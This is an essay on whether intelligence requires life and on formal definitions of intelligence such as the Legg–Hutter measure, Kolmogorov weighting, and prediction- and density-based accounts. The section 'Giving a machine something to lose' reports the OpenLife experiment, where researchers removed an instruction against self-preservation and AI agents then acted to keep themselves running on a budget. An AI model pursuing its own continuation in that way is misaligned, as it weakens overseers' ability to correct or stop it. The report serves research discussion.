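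If your behaviour is the same after every replacement, you can still accomplish the same goals, so under the goal definition you are exactly as intelligent at the end as at the start. This argument about intelligence doesn't depend on whether an experience could fade unnoticed.

Both versions assume that perfect replacement parts are possible, which Chirimuuta's evidence about brain chemistry gives some reason to doubt. This doubt matters little for intelligence, because a machine that reached its goals by a completely different route would count just as well. It matters a great deal for consciousness, because the argument supports consciousness only in machines that preserve the organisation of a conscious brain, and not in equally capable machines built on another plan.

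## The case that intelligence needs a living body

### When the charge of chauvinism is fair

People who claim that only living things can be intelligent can answer the charge of carbon chauvinism by naming a property that living things have, saying what it does for intelligence, and explaining why machines lack it. The charge is fair if they include life in their definition of intelligence and then present the conclusion that machines cannot be intelligent as a discovery.

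The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks for much the same thing in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), though his subject is consciousness. Sceptics who think that computers will never match what conscious animals can do have to show that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. Other sceptics think that a computer could do everything a frog does and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with many different chemistries, and that it would be odd if only a few of them were conscious. Anyone who accepts this but excludes computer chips has to explain why.

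*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious machines, includes the claim that consciousness requires being part of a living system, whatever that implies about the system's organisation. This claim fails the test because it rests on no property except life itself.

### Goals of one's own

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are special because they produce themselves, a property called autopoiesis. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains this with a single cell. Metabolism makes the cell's proteins, fats and nucleic acids. These molecules fold and assemble into working parts, including the membrane, but only in the right chemical surroundings. The membrane maintains those surroundings, which metabolism also depends on, by controlling what enters and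 leaves. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but does not make itself.

A cell that stops producing itself falls apart, so some things are good for it and others are bad, whatever anybody thinks about it. When a bacterium swims towards nutrients, it pursues a goal that nobody gave it. A thermostat has a target temperature only because someone set one. Jaeger uses this contrast to argue about machines:

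1. General intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals.
2. Only something that produces and maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. Algorithms do not produce themselves. People supply their objectives, their data and the computers they run on.
4. So AI of the present kind will not become generally intelligent, however large the models get.

Jaeger's claim is about agency, the capacity to act on one's own behalf, and it bears on intelligence only through the premise about setting goals. Maturana and Varela's claim was about cognition, and they called living itself "a process of cognition". Taken as a definition, this counts bacteria as cognitive and excludes any machine that isn't alive, regardless of what either can do. The philosopher Evan Thompson, Varela's co-author, was concerned with meaning. According to *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), this tradition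 holds that an organism does more than manipulate symbols, and that things mean something to it because it is constantly producing itself.

Jaeger argues that living things have goals of their own because they produce themselves, and that computers lack this property because engineers deliberately separate software from hardware. This argument avoids carbon chauvinism, since he holds that living matter differs from other matter in "organization rather than composition".

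Jaeger and Tegmark disagree about whether intelligence includes setting one's own goals, which Tegmark's dinner robot did not do. Jaeger takes this requirement from a published list of seven features of general intelligence, which also includes common sense and coping with ill-defined situations. He grants that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, so he and Tegmark could agree about everything the robot does and disagree only about whether to call it intelligent. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count creating new goals as a human property, not a part of intelligence, and say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent. An engineer does not seem less clever because her employer chooses which bridges she designs. Jaeger could answer that she has other goals of her own, but her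 skill with bridges does not seem to depend on them.

The premise that only self-producing things have their own goals is stronger, because it fills a gap in Tegmark's account, which leaves it partly up to the observer whether something has a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to such accounts because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. If an observer only has to identify a preferred state, we cannot tell a system's own norms from purposes the observer reads into it. A cell's goal has a basis in the cell itself, because the cell produces itself. But López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn biologists against treating agency as a basic feature of life that needs no explanation, and they doubt that inner purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

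Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a rich and changing environment, and that some other goal could demand as much intelligence. This is a good answer to the view that only the struggle to survive could produce intelligence, but it doesn't address Jaeger's claim about what makes a goal belong to the system that pursues it.

Another reply is that trained AI systems have "grown" too. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper mainly about consciousness, answers that an embryo builds its own body, while training only adjusts numbers on an unchanging machine to reduce an error that people have defined. The difference is real, but it concerns where a system's goals come from, not how well the system achieves them.

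### Giving a machine something to lose

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) took a step toward an artificial system with goals of its own in this sense. The researchers gave six AI agents memory, internet access and a budget, but no tasks. Each agent was built around a language model, a program that generates text. Every call to the model used up some of the budget, and an agent that ran out would "die". Partway through, the researchers deleted a standing instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life.

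The agents then did much more without prompting, though the researchers made several changes at once and cannot say how much each contributed. None of the agents earned enough to keep going on a starting balance of $600, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. No agent earned income on its own until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one of them had compiled.

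Masumori and colleagues blame this partly on the internet, where phone checks and CAPTCHAs shut out anything that is not a person. They also blame the agents' language models, which solve assigned problems competently but were much weaker at finding the problems that would help keep them running. Jaeger would expect a difference like this. However, newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and the goal definition can describe the result without mentioning life, as very little ability to achieve the goal of supporting oneself financially.

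The budget was not a metabolism, because it paid for computers that other people had built, and Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have achieved autopoiesis. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which considers whether such systems are alive under several definitions, discusses the objection that a language model depends on machines and code it does not make. Dependence alone cannot settle the question, because animals depend on plants for food and oxygen. Jaeger makes the better point that an algorithm does not have to do anything to persist. People can erase and reload it as often as they like, and it works as well as before.

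Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, and mathematicians have known for decades how to do it. But a simulated cell doesn't build the computer it runs on. For real self-production, he thinks, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware for its own purposes, and this would require a new kind of computing and much more flexible materials. He is not sure that anyone can overcome these obstacles, and he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come from a biological laboratory. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes organisms as autonomous by nature and looks to them for principles that engineers could use.

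### Uses that nobody could list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that organisms can do something that no algorithm can. They draw a conclusion about general intelligence from an argument about agency. The argument begins with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to something with a goal. A car maker designs an engine block to drive a car, but the block can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what the user wants and what else is available. We also can't deduce one use, such as cracking coconuts, from another, such as holding down paper.

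Roli and colleagues go on to argue that an algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and rules it starts with. It could work out how to open the coconut if it had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Without that information, it could calculate forever and not find the answer. They compare a program to a set of Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by how the bricks connect, whereas a person can also use sticky tape and a cutter. They conclude that algorithms cannot improvise, and that AI of the current kind therefore cannot achieve general intelligence.

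Giving the program a body would not help, in their view. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By bumping into the block, it might detect that the block is hard and sharp, but it cannot tell that these properties matter and that the block's sliding to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, and no single step brings the robot measurably closer to the goal, the robot can succeed only by luck.

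A program can find things that nobody listed, which is a problem for this argument. A chess program chooses moves without a list of all the positions it will meet. Similarly, a few general facts about hardness, corners and breaking apply to countless objects and uses that no programmer considered. A system that learns about materials and forces from data may begin with very general knowledge.

Roli and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply. They grant that nobody writes out a deep-learning system's categories, but say that the training set-up contains them "implicitly" and that designers choose what counts as improvement. This use of "implicitly" is too broad. If everything a program can work out was already implicit in it, then by definition no program could discover anything new, and the charge of chauvinism would be fair. By the same standard, a person's new idea was implicit in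 that person's brain and experience. Roli and colleagues would deny this because they think organisms are not computing machines, which is what their argument was supposed to prove.

They make the same claim about mathematics, arguing that progress depends on insight and that insight is not algorithmic. Yet machines now make mathematical discoveries, including the new algorithms that Ma and Narayanan cite. So either insight can be algorithmic, or some mathematical discoveries do not require it.

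*Emergence of Organisms* gives the example of robots that sweep floors. One hits an obstacle and gets a dent, which happens to fit some bumps in the floor near the charging sockets. The robot now reaches the sockets faster, although nobody had listed this use for a dent. If the robots reproduced and passed on their dents, selection would preserve this one. So a machine can acquire a new use by luck, as organisms often do, provided that something then retains what works.

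Roli and colleagues also say that machines lack actions that come from "the historicity of internal organization", meaning a history in which each state of the organism helps to produce the next, including its physical parts. This is more than memory, though one commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* calls it a grand name for memory and answers that language models have gigabytes of that. Still, it is unclear why anyone would need that kind of history to crack a coconut.

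In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues restate the argument in terms of relevance and extend it to agency, cognition and consciousness. Before solving a problem, an organism has to pick out what matters. Different things matter to a paramecium and a porpoise, though both live in water, because the paramecium has to drill through something like syrup while the porpoise has to deal with currents and drag. Jaeger had argued in 2023 that no algorithm can make this selection, because searching for the relevant facts requires a well-defined set of places to look, and that set can't be defined without already settling what is relevant.

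If that regress stopped machines, it would stop bacteria too. Jaeger says it doesn't stop bacteria because they have evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. So evolution did the selecting beforehand. Training could do the same for a machine, unless an evolved mechanism belongs to a bacterium in a way that a trained one doesn't belong to a machine. Jaeger and colleagues think it does, because the bacterium's mechanism helps keep it alive. But then the argument about new uses depends on the argument about self-maintenance and can't independently support it.

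Roli and colleagues suggest that engineers might get past the limits of algorithms by building robots or computing devices out of living cells, so they do not rule out every artificial system. They also consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a real agent from a sophisticated mimic, and reply that their account explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the account as biology, but under the goal definition, a mimic that accomplished all the same goals would be just as intelligent.

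### Brains that depend on their context

The biologist and Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman objected to comparing brains with computers on other grounds. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, quotes a 2004 conversation in which Edelman called the brain "context-bound". He said a computer processes only what people have programmed into it, whereas the brain interacts with a body, and the body with its surroundings. He thought the mind develops by selection, as these interactions shape a large repertoire of possibilities, rather than from a single fixed mapping. Gardels presents this as a view about consciousness, but it would also apply to intelligence if flexible behaviour required such a brain.

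Edelman names definite properties, so he is not a chauvinist, but silicon can have those properties. Seth describes experiments from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, a problem Thompson tried to overcome by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Selection had produced these circuits and they depended on their context, but they were not alive. Edelman's picture of the computer also fits a program whose rules were all written by a person much better than it fits a network that learns from data.

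A reader who commented on a forum copy of Gardels's article agreed that brains may well have no clear division between hardware and software, but asked why consciousness, or anything else, should require the lack of one.

### What Seth claims

Seth has offered the most developed answer to that question, but it concerns consciousness. His view, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He adopts a definition of intelligence very close to Tegmark's, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He says intelligence is about what a system does, while consciousness is not, or not primarily.

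Seth starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Some predictions are about the body, and these mainly serve to keep its condition within safe limits. He thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. The regulation continues down to single neurons, which also have to keep themselves alive. Some of their electrical spikes may prevent harmful chemicals from building up, so a neuron's signalling is mixed up with its metabolism. Nitric oxide also carries signals in the brain, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon copy of the brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

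Seth concludes that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are, which gives him a reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness. This doesn't prove that life is necessary for consciousness, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that he treats the two claims separately. If computation is not enough, ordinary computers are very probably not conscious, whether or not biological naturalism is true.

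Seth is much more permissive about intelligence. He treats it as a matter of doing, so an accurate enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may be intelligent behaviour, and he notes that computers do play chess. He thinks some forms of intelligence might be achievable only by biological systems, because no simulation could reproduce the relevant processes well enough. Even if so, this would limit what machines can do without showing that they have no intelligence. People who cite Seth to support a biology-only definition of intelligence have therefore misread him.

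Seth also escapes the charge of chauvinism about consciousness. He allows that life need not be carbon-based, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. The replies to his article mostly concern whether he has picked the right properties. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, Seth may have identified something that matters for consciousness, but a machine could have it without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing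 limits on what conscious things could be made of.

### Grounding without a body

Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-language dictionary can look up a word, but will find only more words they don't know. The symbols need some connection to things outside the dictionary. Explaining how symbols get that connection is called the symbol grounding problem. Supporters of embodied cognition, who think that minds depend on bodies, argue that only a body acting in the world can provide the connection.

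Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. For them, grounding means that symbols have consistent, causal links to something outside the symbols. They define intelligence as having four properties, and argue that a program without a body could have each of them:

- Motivation requires some states to be better than others. Feedback from the environment can establish which they are.
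- Prediction does not need grounding at all. Language models predict text very well from statistical patterns.
- Understanding cause and effect requires acting and observing the result, but a digital environment with consistent rules is enough for that.
- Learning from experience requires feedback and a way to improve. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without a body.

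Ma and Narayanan give the example of an agent that lives on the internet, writes its own software tools and has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell code or data processing, compare the returns and concentrate on whatever paid best. A human helper would pass the bot checks but contribute no ideas. The OpenLife agents were in a similar position and earned $5, but nobody had assigned them the goal of making money, and they had to pay for their computing, which Ma and Narayanan assume is practically free.

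The argument depends on the four properties. Jaeger would add setting one's own goals and reject the conclusion. A supporter of embodied cognition could also object that learning about causes might be impossible in practice without a body, even if understanding them doesn't require one by definition. Ma and Narayanan partly concede this. They expect artificial intelligence to arise in embodied systems first, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build, but they regard that difficulty as a practical limit. They also consider the objection that a program without a body would have no feel for physical objects, and reply that such a program could still accomplish goals in a digital environment.

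Grounding meets the test for a fair condition on intelligence because it is a specific property with a specific function, and some machines have it while others do not. A model that only predicts text, and never acts or receives feedback, would fall short on Ma and Narayanan's account because it has no motivation and no way to learn what its actions cause. The goal definition is less strict, since each correct translation would count toward the same model's intelligence.

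## Mathematical versions of the goal definition

Tegmark did not specify which goals count as complex, and he denied that a single number could measure intelligence. Ten years before *Life 3.0*, two computer scientists had published a formula that assigns a number to the complexity of a task and a single score to every possible agent. The score depends on how much weight each task gets, a weakness it shares with the totals for the chess and Go programs.

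### Earlier versions of the wording

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The definition appears in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for general readers that he last revised on 12 November 2007. Other researchers were already quoting it from a 2004 version.

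McCarthy's phrase "computational part" excludes success that comes from strength or money. Chen imagines an ordinary person inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. This person can solve many more problems but is no more intelligent. McCarthy's wording implies this directly, whereas Tegmark has to separate a person's ability from their means to reach the same conclusion. But McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent. He thought the procedure mattered as well as the result, since he complained that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding.

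The AI researcher Ben Goertzel comes closest to Tegmark's wording. His text *Intelligence, Mind* defines intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment" and credits the definition to his 1993 book *Structure of Intelligence*, which explains why the environment matters. A chess program handles only a few kinds of piece in a few kinds of pattern, while a rat can find its way through the streets of New York, which no machine could do at the time. Being well adapted is not enough for intelligence either, because a cockroach is probably better adapted to its surroundings than we are to ours.

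On Goertzel's definition, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if its goals are more complex in total, or if it achieves them in more complex environments. To make this rigorous, he needed a mathematical measure of complexity. In *intelligence*, a message to an online mailing list, Goertzel (2002) warned, rightly as it turned out, that such measures "tend to rely on slippery things like Universal Turing Machines". A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program.

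The formula comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. In all ten, an individual deals more or less successfully with surroundings it does not fully know in advance. They concluded that intelligence is the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition Seth also adopts. The journal version appeared online on 10 November 2007, two days before McCarthy's last revision.

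Their definition drops the word "complex" and emphasizes breadth. Like Tegmark, they did not want to limit intelligence to any one kind of hardware, whether silicon or neurons.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, an agent is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and sends back actions. Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal without assuming that it understands language. Much as animal trainers use treats, the formula uses a reward, which is a number that the environment sends after each action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. If we want it to win at chess, we put it in an environment that rewards winning.

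In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, "one head" is right half the time and the other two guesses are each right a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the same history. Neither rule specifies what the agent is made of or how it chooses. The agent also does not need goals of its own, although Jaeger considers them necessary for general intelligence.

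The agent's success in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 a round, and earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. To avoid choosing a stopping point, Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own limit on how long it is worth waiting for reward, and V is always between 0 and 1.

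### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, given enough time. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen.

Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. Both answers fit the four numbers, but a person who answers 58 gets no marks.

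A simple guess can also go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one in turn, "Yes or no?" Saying yes earns the note and saying no loses it, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent person is saying yes. But the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive by luck. The measure therefore has to reward choices that would usually work. It can do this by giving more weight to simple environments, because a game with a hidden exception takes longer to describe than the same game without one.

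The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For most strings of random digits, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. Multiplying the agent's expected reward in each environment by the weight of that environment, and adding up the results, gives the Legg–Hutter measure:

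Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all allowed environments μ. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score is between 0 and 1.

### What happens to "complex goals"

The formula replaces Tegmark's vague word "complex" with a number of bits, but this number measures the complexity of an environment, not how hard it is to succeed there. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is a perfect strategy. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, but the formula's weights depend only on the environment's complexity.

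*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) keeps goals but defines difficulty as a goal's complexity relative to the ability of an individual or a benchmark. This fits the way people talk, since the same sum is hard for a child and easy for an accountant. But if difficulty depends on who is trying, we have to agree on a benchmark before we can compare two systems by the difficulty of what they achieve.

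The Legg–Hutter measure gives less weight to success in complex environments, unlike older definitions such as Goertzel's, which give more weight to complex goals. A specialist in one complex task therefore scores very badly. If the shortest program for the game of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It takes that action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. This program outranks Deep Blue because it can do fairly well in a huge number of simple environments where Deep Blue is useless.

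By Tegmark's rule, neither of these programs is more intelligent than the other, since Deep Blue is better at chess. His definition counts skill at chess as narrow intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter set out to measure only general intelligence. Their ranking follows from that choice, though it will seem strange to someone who thinks that beating Kasparov took more intelligence than keeping a table of rewards.

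Other results are easier to accept. An agent that acts at random scores lower than the table-keeping program, which scores lower than a version that remembers two rounds instead of one. A version that also plans two rounds ahead scores higher still. To show why planning helps, Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide. Resting at the bottom always gives a small reward, while climbing gives none but leads to a much bigger reward on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

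Legg and Hutter's measure has no cut-off between intelligent and unintelligent things. Some environments give reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing scores more than zero. If we treat a stone as an agent that always takes the same action, the stone has a little intelligence too. Tegmark can avoid this conclusion because he denies that a falling stone has a goal, but Legg and Hutter can't, because in their framework the environment supplies the goal and the agent doesn't need to have one. In Block's terms, their measure is more liberal than Tegmark's definition in this respect.

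### How the ranking can flip

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one word in a language with a built-in command for it, and many lines in a language without one. Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. An invented example with three environments shows how this affects the scores. Agent A succeeds only in the first environment, and agent B succeeds only in the other two.

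| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K (weight) on machine 1 | K (weight) on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.125) |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 3 (0.125) | 2 (0.25) |

On machine 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so B is more intelligent. The agents and the rewards they earn in each environment are the same on both machines.

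Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. For many purposes this hardly matters, since an extra 100 bits is negligible in the description of a file a million bits long. But the weights in the formula are powers of two, so an extra 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In the invented case, changes of at most two bits in each K are enough to reverse the ranking.

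Legg and Hutter (2007) knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranked higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They used a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less.

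One of their constructions is an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action, and its later actions make little difference.

They also proved that any strategy a computer could follow, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the best possible score with a suitable choice of reference machine.

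The result also applies to AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but by definition it gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On another machine, its score can be close to the lowest possible. To show this, Leike and Hutter give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen strategy, but gives it the minimum reward forever once it does anything else. An AIXI with these weights follows the strategy to avoid that penalty, so it never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist. If the strategy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half.

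One can object that these reference machines are rigged. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Markus Müller looked for one in how easily universal machines can imitate one another, and proved that his method could not produce it. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary one with a short translator, but then we have to choose the ordinary machine. This restriction also rules out little. A machine that makes AIXI stick to a chosen strategy until its expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

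Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". This is a little too strong, because an agent's score is a matter of fact once we fix the machine, just as the chess and Go totals are once we fix w. The theorem also shows only that *some* machine favours doing nothing, not that any machine a sensible person would choose does so. But a single score still depends on somebody's decision about which environments matter most, and mathematics alone doesn't settle that decision, so the result supports Tegmark's objection to single scores.

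A result in the same paper is also a problem for Tegmark's all-goals rule, which ranks programs without weights. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does better than another in some without doing worse in others. Suppose one agent seems to be better than another at everything. If they behave differently, they must choose different actions in some situation. We can then define an environment that leads to that situation and gives a reward of 1 forever after the weaker agent's choice, but nothing after the stronger agent's choice. The weaker agent does better there, so the rule does not rank the two.

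An environment that punishes good chess moves is a silly test of intelligence, and Tegmark would surely leave success in it off his list of goals. But he would then be deciding which goals matter, which is the same kind of decision as choosing the weights.

### What nobody can compute

Even after we choose a reference machine, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no general method can find K. To be sure that we have the shortest program that generates an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter one by running it, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will eventually stop. The length of any program that generates the environment is an upper limit for K, but a shorter program may exist.

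Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could exploit, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could build a sequence that followed a pattern and still passed them all. This argument defends the formula well as a definition, but less well as an explication in Carnap's sense, which should also lead to useful laws and measurements.

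Practical tests need a substitute for K, such as Levin's complexity, which is computable because it takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used it to build the C-Test, a set of letter sequences graded by complexity. "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has complexity 12 and continues with g. People who took the test got results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. However, the C-Test involves only spotting patterns, not acting, so it measures a small part of what the formula covers.

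Legg and Hutter could not say whether a person would score higher on their measure than the learning programs of 2007. Human brains are specialised for the information that human senses supply, and most computable environments would supply a very different kind.

### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorems associated with David Wolpert. Roughly, according to these theorems, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

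Suppose, for example, that the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence are 0 and 0, so the full sequence is either 000 or 001. If both are equally likely, predicting 0 or 1 for the third digit is right half the time, and someone who has noticed the pattern has no advantage over someone who guesses. But if the simpler sequence, 000, is twice as likely as the other, predicting 0 is right two times out of three.

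Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. They are right, and the same point refutes the claim that the theorems rule out general intelligence. Nothing suggests that all possible patterns are equally likely in our world, and Tegmark and Lin's argument that the laws of nature are simple is a reason to think they are not.

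The theorems show that no agent can be good at achieving goals in general unless some kinds of environment count for more than others. The Legg–Hutter definition avoids them, but that does not prove that its weights are the right ones for our world. Legg and Hutter also leave open the possibility that a different theorem might limit how well a computable agent could score, and they say their definition would then perhaps be too broad.

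### Defining intelligence by prediction

Several recent definitions try to do without goals and rewards. Chen objects that rewards are a poor way to compare people with machines. A program may play a puzzle game only for the score, while a person may give up some points to have more fun. Results can also mislead us about how someone achieved them. If a child in the marshmallow experiment ends up with extra marshmallows, the result alone doesn't show whether the child foresaw this or made a lucky choice.

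Chen therefore considers defining intelligence as the ability to predict. One advantage is that it is fairly easy to check whether a prediction came true. Another is that prediction helps explain how an agent achieves its goals, which the goal definition leaves out. An agent that could not predict the results of its actions would in effect be choosing them at random.

However, prediction alone is too broad a definition of intelligence, because it would include weather-forecasting systems, which most people would not call intelligent. It also leaves out what people do with their predictions. Someone who foresees rain and takes an umbrella would count as exactly as intelligent as someone who foresees it equally well and gets wet.

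Chen's solution is to define intelligence as the ability to predict accurately *and* to benefit from the predictions. But a benefit is very close to a goal and, like goals in Tegmark's account, depends on an observer. For example, whether people see an animal licking its wound as intelligent depends on whether they think licking helps wounds heal or causes infection. Chen accepts this and says that the ordinary concept of intelligence is partly subjective. Chen's definition adds an explanation of how success comes about, but it still relies on goals.

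### Defining intelligence by analogy

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from programs that generate pictures and videos. These often have no clear environment, goal or reward, so the Legg–Hutter framework fits them badly. Ng proposes that intelligence is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. The examples can differ greatly, so someone who has seen a horse and invents the car has produced another example of "conveyances for human transport".

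To measure this ability, we choose judges, who can be people or programs, to score both the originals and the new examples. The system is "ε-intelligent" for that concept if no judge's scores for the two sets differ by more than ε. Suppose a system imitates frames from Studio Ghibli's animated films, and the judge whose scores differ most gives the real frames 0.95 and the imitations 0.90. The gap is 0.05, so the system passes if ε is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.01. Ng treats the Turing test as a special case in which the examples are human replies and the judges are people trying to spot the machine.

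This definition handles creative work well and needs no reward. It improves little on Tegmark's, though, because making a convincing Ghibli frame can itself be a complex goal. Choosing the concept and the judges is also the same kind of decision as choosing goals and weights.

Ng's definition is also extremely liberal. Ng counts a species producing offspring and a company producing goods under one brand as expressions of intelligence, and allows systems that rely on memorising. If memorising is enough, a photocopier performs perfectly, because no judge can tell its output from the original. The formula does not require new examples instead of copies, though Ng could add that requirement.

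### Defining intelligence by information density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes the opposite view of memorising. Choi's measure, intelligence density, is

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other. A river has a density close to zero because it responds to every slope in nearly the same way.

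A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. The density falls as the table grows. A table for numbers of up to two digits has 10,000 entries of about 14 bits each, and its density is about 0.0001. A program that multiplies by a general method stays the same length however large the numbers get. If the program is 1,000 bits long and we count one output per problem, its density is about 0.07 for ten-digit numbers and 6.6 for thousand-digit numbers, and the density grows without limit as the numbers get longer. In Choi's terms, the program *knows* multiplication rather than memorising it as the table does.

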